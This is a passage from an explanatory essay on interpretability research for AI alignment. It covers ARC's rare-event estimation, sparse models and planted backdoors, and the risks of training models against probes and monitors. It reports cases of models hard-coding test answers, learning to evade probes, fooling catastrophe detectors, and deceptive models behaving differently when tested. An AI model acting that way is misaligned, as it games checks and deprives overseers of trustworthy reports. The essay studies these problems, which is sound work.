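For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. The researchers then changed the output to indicate whether a rare event had occurred, and compared their method with about 5,700 random samples. That many samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method was off by less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it kept beating the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

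The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The method also has good guarantees only for random weights, whereas the networks people use are trained. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest, run with AIcrowd, to improve the method. The prizes total at least $100,000, but the contest starts with random networks. AIcrowd calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

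*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, shows how hard trained networks are to understand. One family of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two. ARC's researchers worked out from its weights exactly where its decisions go wrong and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three.

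They have not managed the same for a network with 432 parameters that handles lists of ten. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one, though it has more neurons. But they could not account for most of the trained network's neurons, and they would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate its accuracy from its structure as well as sampling does. Their partial understanding was useful for building a more accurate network, but not enough to calculate how often the existing one fails.

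Better sampling is a serious alternative. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling can, by drawing more samples from the unusual end of the range and then correcting for this. ARC's own earlier work, described in Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, compared methods on language models with one to four layers. Searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from activations, though both beat plain sampling.

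However, sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, and a deceptive model that misbehaves only on inputs that are clearly not tests would violate that assumption. A method that works from the weights does not have to make that assumption.

The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes a similar objection to ARC's explanations. An explanation has to cover hidden scheming, the objection goes, even though scheming adds nothing to the performance being explained, and it has to do this without also covering endless other details that don't matter. ARC replied in 2026 that the answers are now clearer and bolder, though not necessarily more comforting.

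Paul Christiano, who recently returned to run ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the staff's work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he describes two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He considers ARC's approach the best single backup plan in case existing alignment methods stop working. If it fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A 10% chance is low for something to rely on, but reasonable for research that would greatly reduce the risk if it succeeded.

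### Building models that are easier to explain

Developers could train models to be simpler inside, instead of trying to explain whatever training produces. In work published in November 2025, Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. The small circuits Gao cited in defence of the ambitious strategy came from this work.

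They then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could still do a simple programming task, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers could follow every step of the quotation-mark circuit. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head copies the answer to the end.

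Fewer connections should also make proofs easier, because unexplained errors have fewer places to enter and combine. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody would build a leading model this way. The team also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The team has also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that researchers can study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. This would avoid the cost of building a leading model that is sparse, but the sparse model would again be a stand-in, and the ordinary model might contain mechanisms that the sparse one lacks.

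### When the weights might hide something

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible test will detect, in some cases even with full access to the weights. So no interpretability tool can rule out planted behaviour in every possible model.

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts this in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, but argues that it has little bearing on the models people actually train. Ordinary training finds only algorithms that a network can learn step by step, and he thinks these are a special class, far less tangled than the worst cases that cryptographers can construct. He compares them to ordinary software, where people routinely verify real programs even though no method can prove things about every possible program.

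He also hopes that networks have what physicists call separation of scales. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking its atoms, because the atoms affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If deception is similarly a large-scale behaviour, a monitor might check each word a model writes for a handful of such behaviours and ignore the smaller-scale details.

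Vaintrob is probably right that Goldwasser's result is a poor reason to give up on interpretability, because it concerns someone who deliberately hides something, and in ordinary training nobody is trying to hide anything. But his argument shows only that trained networks need not be as hard to understand as the worst case. They could still be too hard to understand in practice. ARC's researchers still can't explain a 432-parameter network that came from ordinary training.

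The comparison with software also makes his case look stronger than it is. He gives verified versions of the Linux kernel as an example, but the kernel with the famous proof is seL4, a separate program thousands of times smaller than Linux. Engineers can ignore atoms because physicists worked out why small-scale effects average out in steel. Gross and colleagues got stuck because they had no such explanation for their networks. Vaintrob himself calls his account a "plausible myth" and gives no part of it more than even odds. He offers it only to show that some basic interpretability research is worth doing, and it is enough to show that.

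Michael Winer writes in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that analysing a finished model could be hopeless if somebody had deliberately scrambled its weights. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This could work for a developer who controls the whole training run, but it would not help someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

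### Writing down what to prove

Even a perfect proof guarantees only the property that someone has specified, and nobody has yet specified exactly what it means for a model to be honest with its users.

For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change smaller than ε to a given photograph's colour values will alter the label. They chose this property because it is easy to state. It does not cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object. They would rather prove that the classifier is right about every picture that a person would call a cat, but nobody can write that as a formula.

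The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan has the same gap, because it depends on a catastrophe detector. In 2025 ARC suggested building one from a team of language models that carefully investigate each output, but conceded that a smarter model could fool this detector into passing a catastrophic output. An accurate estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm could then be useless, because it wouldn't measure how often catastrophes happen. Training the model to lower that estimate would again be optimising against a proxy.

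Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is deciding what to align a model to. He wants AI that improves the world as the user would eventually judge it, without swaying that judgement in the AI's favour. He considers telling improvement apart from influence an unsolved technical problem. ARC also hopes to recognise when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, which would reduce the need for a complete specification. But according to Winer, nobody has yet stated this hope as a precise conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it.

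Narrower properties are easier to state, and developers can sometimes enforce them from outside the model. An operating system built on seL4 could stop a model from opening a network connection even if nobody understood the model, as long as the assumptions of seL4's proof hold. But it would not stop the model from persuading somebody with access to open the connection for it.

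## What happens when training uses the tools that read a model?

Developers can train a probe on examples of honesty even if they can't define honesty exactly. They have mostly used probes as monitors, but reinforcement learning can use a probe's numerical score as a reward, so developers can also train the model itself to get better scores.

Training a model with a probe can make the model more useful, but it also makes the probe harder to rely on as a security check. Developers can use a probe that recognises made-up facts as a reward, to give customers a more accurate model, or use it to check whether a finished model is presenting something as true that it represents internally as false. The check is informative because nobody has trained the model to pass it. After training on the probe, a good score could mean that the model has become more honest or that the probe has stopped working,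 and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

### The objection

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turns this worry into a rule. Developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the method that produced the output or on what researchers find when they analyse that method. He argues that developers need this analysis to detect misbehaviour, and that training on it teaches the model to obscure its thinking, so they lose sight of that thinking when they most need to see it.

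A reader's comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026), a post in favour of such training, offers a simple way to calculate what a spoiled check costs. Suppose a company trains one model after another until one passes its audit. Each model has a chance c of being misaligned and caught, and a chance u of being misaligned and missed. The chance that the released model is misaligned is then:

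u / (1 − c)

If c is 27% and u is 3%, this comes to about 4%. If the company instead trains on the audit tool, and the tool then catches nothing, the misaligned share would be 30% before any benefit from that training. Training would have to fix about 86% of those models to match the 4%. The post's author objected that a real model behaves well on some occasions and badly on others, so it is not simply aligned or misaligned. That is true, but a company that gives up a working audit still needs a large improvement from training to make up for it.

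### Goodfire's probes as rewards

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire did roughly what Mowshowitz warns against. They wanted Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to hallucinate less (state fewer falsehoods as fact). Reinforcement learning works well for maths and code because a program can check each answer immediately. Checking a biography takes a person or a large model with web search, and either is too expensive to use millions of times.

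The team therefore paid for fact-checking once and taught probes to imitate it. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, four times each. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then looked up about five million claims from the answers and found that 23% were unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to put those claims right. From these labels, the team trained four probes on Gemma's activations and used them like this:

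1. Gemma answers a question, and the first probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. The second probe estimates the chance that each claim is a hallucination, and flags those at 70% or more.
3. For each flagged claim, the model writes several replies. In each one it stands by the claim, corrects it or withdraws it.
4. The third probe scores the corrections and the fourth scores the withdrawals.
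5. Training makes the replies with higher scores more likely.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the learning model's text, rather than the activations of the learning model itself. A shift in the learning model's internal representations therefore doesn't change its score unless its text also changes. The frozen copy also judges whether each reply is readable and specific, and a reply that fails gets no reward or a small penalty. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team capped the reward for withdrawals at 0.65.

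The main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, but the trained model alone achieves only a small part of it. The rest requires running the probes while the model answers, inserting its corrections into the text, and choosing each correction from 32 attempts.

| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections kept outside the answer | 31% |
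| Untrained model with probes, corrections inserted | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections inserted | about 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 attempts | 58% |

Inserting the corrections helps so much because, once its own admission of a mistake is in the text, the model answers more carefully and stops building on the error. This works even with the untrained model. The original Gemma averaged about 17.5 hallucinations per answer. The full system reduced this to 9.6, or to about 7.4 after subtracting the hallucinations the model later corrected or withdrew and adding the true claims it wrongly disowned.

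When the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained Gemma stood by the claim somewhat more than a third of the time, but the trained model almost never did, probably because it was never rewarded for doing so. This affects only about one claim per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for it, but it is a clear case of a model learning what the reward favours instead of what its designers wanted. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken early correction made the rest of the answer go wrong. In one, the model described a court case while repeatedly saying it had never heard of it.

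Otherwise the training did little visible harm. Scores on nine of ten standard tests moved by a point or less, and the score on the tenth, a general knowledge test called MMLU, fell by two points. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims as before, so it had not simply learned to say less.

Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000, about 90 times as much. The $3,818 excludes the cost of having Gemini check five million claims beforehand, so developers save the most if they reuse the probes many times. Having Gemma grade its own replies would have been cheaper, but the probes were better at selecting corrections. When the researchers chose the best of 256 attempts by the untrained model, selecting with the probes fixed 34%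 of correctly flagged claims, compared with 22% when Gemma made the selection. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made it hallucinate more. The activations therefore contained information that the model could not express when prompted, and the team used that information to improve a product.

The probes still worked after training. The detection probe caught 62% of hallucinations before and 61% after. When the team used the two grading probes to choose among replies, the trained model corrected about 55% of correctly flagged claims, whether the probes read its own activations or the frozen copy's. In its announcement of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire concludes that the model's behaviour was far easier to change than its representations.

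This is good evidence that training on a probe doesn't always ruin it. It is weaker evidence that the probes' readings are accurate, because Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results, with much the same instructions. If Gemini makes systematic mistakes, the probes may have learned them, and the evaluation would not show it. The researchers did check more than 500 examples by hand.

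The task was also a friendly one, because a model that doesn't know a fact can always earn a reward by admitting it.

### What happens when cheating pays

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied a harder case. A model had to write a short program and could see the test that would score it, so it could hard-code the expected result instead of solving the problem. The training also rewarded short answers, which made the shortcut even more attractive. To discourage cheating, the researchers subtracted a probe's suspicion score P, multiplied by a penalty λ, from the reward for passing the test:

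R = R_task − λP

They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning puts only indirect pressure on the activations that the probe reads. For an answer y, a training step moves the weights roughly in this direction:

A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and A(y) measures how much better y's reward was than average. The probe's score affects A(y), but A(y) is a constant in the update, so the gradient applies only to the probability of the text. Training can therefore make a suspicious answer rarer, but nothing in the formula pushes the model to write the same answer with different activations. If developers instead add the probe's score to the loss and compute gradients through the probe, training has a direct way to change the activations without changing the behaviour.

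Indirect pressure still affects how often a model cheats. Suppose half of a model's answers are cheats and the probe catches 95% of them. Of 1,000 answers, 500 are honest, 475 are cheats that the probe catches, and 25 are cheats that it misses. If training reinforces the honest answers and the missed cheats equally, cheating drops from 50% to about 5%. But the probe can't reduce it any further, and if the missed cheats pass the test more often than honest answers do, they will become more common. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* expects an accurate probe to do mostly good at first, because reinforcement learning selects among things the model already does, and at the start nearly all the difference in scores comes from real differences in behaviour.

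Taufeeque and colleagues also found that representations can drift even when training involves no probe. They took general deception probes and measured how often each scored a dishonest answer higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After ordinary training on the coding task, with no probe penalty, results fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding the penalty did not make the drift worse. A new probe trained on this task identified the hard-coded answers perfectly, so the information was still there, but the general probes no longer detected it.

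One explanation is that the model had stopped treating the shortcut as deceptive. The share of its responses that called hard-coding acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% after it. In that case the deception probes may have been accurate, but they wouldn't have helped a developer catch cheating. Mowshowitz's rule wouldn't prevent this, so developers who never train on a probe still have to test whether it works on the finished model.

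Training produced honest models when two penalties were high enough. The first subtracted λ times the probe's suspicion score from the reward. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems honestly, and the probe gives hard-coded answers a score of 0.9 and honest ones 0.1. The average reward is then 1 − 0.9λ for cheating and 0.6 − 0.1λ for honesty, so honesty gets the higher reward only if λ is above 0.5. The second penalty was on KL divergence from the original model, which helped because that model rarely cheated. With both penalties high, the honest models passed the tests as often as models that had never had a reason to cheat, and this held for all four models in the study. However, Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed.

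Other experiments have found that models can learn to evade a probe when training rewards them for evading it.

### Is the other check really independent?

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, suggests a compromise in which some tools are used in training and others are kept for the final test. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly. A final audit happens only once, so it can use slower and more thorough tools, such as activation oracles or teams of AI agents that investigate the model. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent things, so they could all fail together.

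*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (Yudelson, 2026) tested how independent such checks are. Yudelson trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a coding task much like the one in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. He penalised it with a probe in some runs and with a language model that read its answers in others, then checked the monitors he had not used in that run. Training against one monitor sometimes weakened another, even when the two worked in quite different ways. Training against the strongest monitor instead made most of the others better at telling cheating from honest work.

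He used one model, one task and few runs, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. But he could not have predicted which monitors would get worse. He advises developers who rely on a held-out check to have some evidence that training does not damage it. They could test it a few times during training, since the damage tended to build up gradually. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training whenever the check looks bad is selecting for models that pass it, so the check is no longer held out.

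### The argument in 2026

Goodfire wants to do more than reduce hallucinations. McGrath wants developers to see what a model would learn from each example and choose which parts to keep. In his example, a model trained on text that does arithmetic in pirate speech would ordinarily learn both habits, but a developer might want only the arithmetic. McGrath says that deleting the "pirate" part of each update fails because the model learns it another way, so the method has to avoid working against the training objective. Goodfire sells a platform for this kind of work called Silico, which *Understand and debug your AI model* describes as a way to build models with the precision of written software.

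One commenter on *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (February 2026) replied that choosing among the parts of an update would be safe only if developers could identify and correctly interpret all of them. Since they can't, the training pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. This is the proxy problem again, and McGrath's essay gives no general answer to it, though he says every solution is still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a leading model.

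In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda defended research into such training without endorsing its use. He argued that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on a model's behaviour but forbid those based on its internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it knew someone was watching. He also doubted that critics had a reliable test to protect, since he knew of no lie detector he trusted.

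How much he worries depends on how developers use these methods and for what purpose. Developers who train against one fixed probe can probably still read the model by training a new probe afterwards, but repeatedly updating the probe during training might produce a model that no probe can read. He also guesses that using these methods for ordinary product improvements, such as tidier code, would damage audits less than using them to make a model safer. If he is right, a reward threatens audits more when it closely resembles what auditors look for.

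One critic replied to Nanda that if training on outputs goes wrong, developers can look at the written reasoning, and if that goes wrong too, they can look at the activations, but after training on the activations they have nothing left to check. The critic expected companies to adopt any technique that helps their products unless somebody had already proved it harmful. Nanda answered that this is a reason to do the research, and that activations offer many possible checks, which would not necessarily all fail together. He thought leading labs were unlikely to use such methods soon because changing their training systems would be very awkward, but another commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

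Byrnes, who proposed the division between two kinds of understanding, gives a narrower defence in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

 

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, and with Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He writes that training a language model this way is almost certainly a very bad idea unless the tools become good enough to withstand a search for their weaknesses.

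But Byrnes thinks human brains do something similar, mostly without trouble. People feel bad when they just believe that a distant friend is suffering, so a belief inside the brain must be able to trigger the feeling. In his account, that feeling acts as a reward signal that changes what people want, while their beliefs change separately, through learning what is true, so the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs it depends on. He soon added that rewards could still reinforce a bad plan that happened to go undetected. He considers the approach worth studying, but not a full solution.

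The author of *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks the main arrangements from riskiest to safest:

| How training uses the probe | Pressure on the activations it reads |
|---|---|
| Its score is part of the loss, and gradients pass through the probe | Direct |
| Its score is part of the reward | Indirect, through which answers become more common |
| The same, but the probe reads a frozen copy | None, since the copy never changes; only different text changes the score |
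| The reward cannot update the part of the system that the probe reads | None directly, but this is hard to build into a language model |

A July 2026 review of the experiments rejects a blanket ban on such training, but holds that developers must keep some measures that are not correlated with the ones they train on, and should know how strong any correlation is. It concludes that training on internals is most defensible when the pressure is indirect, the penalties are strong and the model has an easy, honest way to earn its reward. It also considers probes safer to train on than written reasoning. Developers can train new probes on other data or layers, but if a model's reasoning moves out of its text, no monitor that reads the text will find it.

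These conditions fit the evidence fairly well, but developers can check some of them more easily than others. They can see whether gradients pass through a probe, but they may not know whether an honest solution is easy to find, particularly on tasks too hard for people to solve. Yudelson's results also suggest that developers can't yet predict which checks will stay independent.

None of these experiments trained a leading model. Gemma and Yudelson's model are more than 200 times smaller than Kimi K3. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation could plausibly undo their result. The experiments also dealt with false facts and shortcuts in short programs, so they reveal little about a model that works for days on one task, or one that can reason about the probe. Yudelson's group plans to find out whether training also weakens the tools companies use in their audits, including natural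 language autoencoders.

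## Is faster progress from better understanding good for alignment?

Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations made a model more accurate and showed other companies how to improve their products. Safety research often helps capabilities in this way too. If it brings powerful AI sooner, the harm depends on how much alignment improves in the meantime.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues take up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that people should speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. This idea is hard to apply to interpretability, because a single finding can both reduce and increase risk.

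### Olah's bet

In the 2019 post that Hubinger published as evhub, Olah accepts that interpretability probably speeds up capabilities. He bets that the benefits are larger because he sees deliberate and automated design of networks as competing. In deliberate design, engineers learn why a model behaves as it does and use that to build the next one. In automated design, a computer tries many networks and keeps whichever scores best.

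If deliberate design works better than automated design, interpretability speeds up capabilities, but it also helps developers know why their systems work and where they are likely to fail. If automated design works better, interpretability does little to speed up progress, and people can still use it for audits. Olah therefore thinks interpretability would speed up capabilities much only if it also helped developers understand their systems.

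Hubinger put the same idea in terms of roads to artificial general intelligence, some shorter than others and some easier to align. If interpretability opens a road that is both shorter and easier to align, the world is better off even if companies always take the shortest road. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require companies to think about safety.

In the discussion of the post, Olah also predicted that interpretability would bring significant benefits well before it accelerated capabilities, because deliberate design was so far behind its rivals. He said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating them. The best example he could think of for a capability gain was a fix for checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images. The fix mostly made models do what people wanted and did little for their benchmark scores.

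Seven years later, the prediction about deliberate design has mostly not come true. Developers have reached today's models through size, data and a lot of trial and error. Scaling laws helped them decide how big to make a model, but don't explain how the finished model works.

A finding can speed up progress without making the new models any better understood. H3's designers used a finding about recall to build a faster architecture, and nobody understood the resulting models any better than the old ones. The lack of deliberate design is therefore less reassuring than Olah's reasoning implies, which is that there should be no acceleration without it. One commenter described in 2019 how this could become a pattern, with understanding always improving but staying a generation behind. Theorists would explain the current models, experimenters would use the explanation to narrow their search,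 and the search would produce a better model that the theorists had not yet explained.

Olah's hopes for engineers' habits have come closer to being realised. He compared machine learning to a country where people have only ever built bridges by piling up wood. Nobody there would notice that a bridge lacked a structural analysis until they had seen one done properly. Something similar has happened with AI. Anthropic examines the internals of its models before release, OpenAI has hired outsiders to do so, and METR publicly criticises the gaps.

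The prediction that safety benefits would come first is harder to judge. Attention sinks and register tokens improved models in 2023, two years before researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and found that its clean safety result was misleading. So the safety benefits did not clearly come first. But interpretability has brought only small gains in both safety and capabilities, so there has been no large acceleration for the safety benefits to precede.

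Olah also expected features to become clearer as models approached human ability, because weak models lack the capacity to form proper concepts. Beyond that point, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Cammarata's neuron counts fit the first prediction, although his figures for the older and newer models are not directly comparable. If the second prediction is also right, interpretability will get harder just as models become most dangerous. Hubinger thought this difficulty might only reflect the limits of human readers, and that people with AI assistance could interpret more capable models.

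### Why the speed-up might come first

Nate Soares, who in 2023 ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI), supports interpretability research but doubts that all of it should stay public. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever got good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first.

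Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect this. He thought that detecting deception properly would require understanding language models well enough to write ordinary code by hand that worked about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that would know a lot about building better models. He saw little sign that today's architectures were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow, because developers had found them largely by guesswork.

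If Bushnaq is right, the modest record of capability gains so far is not very reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, suspect that interpretability's value for capabilities is roughly proportional to its value for alignment. In that case, the lack of large capability gains would mostly show that the tools are still weak. Interpretability has also produced few large successes for either capabilities or alignment, so we can't tell from its record which would come first.

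Olah's opponents also disputed the claim that understanding leads to understandable AI. One of them wrote in 2023 that even if researchers make the components easier to understand, people won't understand a general intelligence built from them. Anyone can learn in ten minutes how each chess piece moves, but that doesn't tell them what a grandmaster will play. This seems right, but a person who knows the moves can at least follow the grandmaster's explanation, so understandable parts are some help.

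Shah objected more generally to worries of this kind. Arnold's dangerous middle stage, in which people know enough to build powerful AI but not enough to make it safe, is an indirect effect of research. Shah gives indirect effects much less weight than direct ones because they depend on more assumptions about the world. The direct effect of understanding AI is that people build systems that do what they want. He added that taking the middle stage seriously would lead to odd conclusions, such as that researchers should rush through it or do all their work in secret.

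The middle stage was speculative in 2019. Believing in it takes fewer assumptions after a year in which models broke into real companies' systems and nobody could say with confidence why. This weakens Shah's discount, but it also weakens Arnold's conclusion. More understanding may lead people into the dangerous stage if it is still ahead, but if they are already in it, more understanding may help them get out.

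### Work that nobody can hurry

Researchers often defend work that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. Soares rejected this defence in 2022 and thought most such research did more harm than good. His main reason was that some alignment work has to happen in sequence. A few people first have to work out how to approach the problem, and each idea depends on the one before. Once they have a framework, many engineers can work on the details at the same time. If the early stage is the bottleneck, progress is limited by calendar time, and hiring more researchers does not provide more of it.

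A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs 15 more years and dangerous capabilities need 10, so alignment comes five years too late. Better understanding makes alignment research a times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast. Alignment then comes first only if

15/a < 10/c, or a/c > 1.5

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a or c.

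| Assumptions | Alignment ready after | Dangerous capabilities after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years late |
| a = 2, c = 1.2 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 10 months early |
| a = 1.5, c = 1.2 | 10 | 8.3 | 20 months late |
| a = 2, c = 1.2, with 5 years of alignment work at a fixed pace | 10 | 8.3 | 20 months late |
| a = 1.5, c = 1.2, with 5 years at a fixed pace | 11.7 | 8.3 | 3 years 4 months late |

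In the third row, research speeds up alignment much more than capabilities, which is the usual defence of such research, but dangerous capabilities still arrive first. In the fourth, alignment would narrowly come first if all the work could be sped up, but five years of it can't be, so dangerous capabilities arrive first again. With those five years fixed and c at 1.2, a would have to exceed 3 for alignment to come first. If c were 2, dangerous capabilities would arrive after five years, and no value of a would be enough.

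But the calculation doesn't fully support Soares either. Every row in which understanding speeds things up has a shorter delay than the five years at the top. Even with the fixed five years, the delay shrinks whenever a is greater than c. If being late by a day is as bad as being late by five years, the shorter delay doesn't help, and in the third row the research has only brought the disaster forward by 20 months. But if nobody knows how long either task will take, a shorter expected delay means a better chance that alignment is ready in time. And if the world can survive an unsafe period, it has less of one to get through. So whether the usual defence works depends a good deal on how much a shorter delay reduces the risk of disaster.

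Slowing capabilities research helps more in this example than one might expect. If a is 1.5 and developers slow capabilities research by a fifth, dangerous capabilities take 12.5 years to arrive, and alignment is ready 10 months before then, even with the fixed five years. The slowdown gives more time for the alignment work that better understanding can't speed up.

The example treats the two kinds of research as separate, which is its biggest weakness. Alignment researchers learn a lot from studying capable models, so some of their work can't start until those models exist. Alignment may also never be finished, since methods that work for one generation of models may fail for the next.

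### When a safer technology invites more risk

The toy calculation also assumes that developers don't react to safety research. But people often respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving less carefully.

A model in *Notes on risk compensation* shows how this could happen with a single AI developer. The developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, measured by what it is worth to the developer. Outside researchers have done an amount S of safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and life without the new system is worth k. The developer's expected payoff is the value of the outcome times the chance of surviving to enjoy it:

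(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. More safety work therefore leads to a more capable system. The chance of survival becomes e^(−1 + k/S). If k is positive, this falls as S rises, so safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. When the system is very dangerous, the developer doesn't deploy it and nobody is at risk, just as the Wright brothers' first aeroplanes would kill very few people today because hardly anyone would fly in them.

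The effect reverses once the developer has no use for more capability. The table shows the case where k = 1 and capability above 3 adds no value.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

Air travel seems to have followed this curve. Early improvements led to more people flying and more crashes. Later ones mostly saved lives, because an airline gains little from flying recklessly.

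A false sense of safety is worse. If only 2 units of safety work exist but the developer believes there are 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of catastrophe is 78% instead of 39%. Charbel-Raphaël worries about this false sense of control, and the worry applies to any interpretability tool that people trust more than they should.

Competition adds another incentive to give up safety for performance. In a 2022 working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm them both. They find that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when the states are not already deploying the riskiest versions. States that have held back out of fear may deploy those versions once they are safer.

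Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model of companies that Trager and Dafoe also worked on with others. Each company trades safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, it can keep the same performance at less risk or get more performance at the same risk. Competition pushes it towards more performance, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. But if companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, they can't trade the added safety for more performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers give safety the least priority.

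In this model, total risk can rise only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that both hold in practice. The single-developer model produces an increase more readily, but it assumes that more capability is always worth having, or at least that the limit is far away. Extra risk-taking seems much more likely to offset part of the safety benefit than to outweigh it. A cheap, reliable probe can let a company release a more capable model that it would otherwise have held back, so the public gets both the model and the safeguard.

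Competitors may also not respond to the level of risk at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people ran a simplified technology race, with the maximum risk they could face set at three levels. Their unsafe choices depended mainly on their position in the race, not on how risky it was. If real developers behave like this, a safer technology will not make them much bolder. But each player's risk fell only on that player, with no shared catastrophe, and companies deciding on a billion-dollar model presumably think harder about the odds.

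Faster safety research can even encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A shared disaster becomes possible only when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety. If both companies stay level with safety, they face no risk but their profits grow more slowly. With a constant disaster risk of λ a year when capabilities are ahead, both do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if

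λ > (1 − g) × G

where G is how fast profits would grow if both raced. Suppose G is 5% a year. If safety advances at a fifth of full speed, restraint pays once the risk of disaster exceeds 4% a year. If safety advances at four-fifths of full speed, a risk above 1% is enough. Better understanding of safety makes it cheaper to wait.

This result differs from the models of risk compensation mainly in how safety research changes the danger. In those models, it makes pushing ahead less dangerous, whereas here it raises the level a company can reach without any danger, so there is less reason to exceed it. Real research probably does some of both. But faster safety progress doesn't guarantee restraint in this model either. Under some conditions, each company races because it expects the other to, even when safety advances almost as fast as development can. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint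 is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress from each other.

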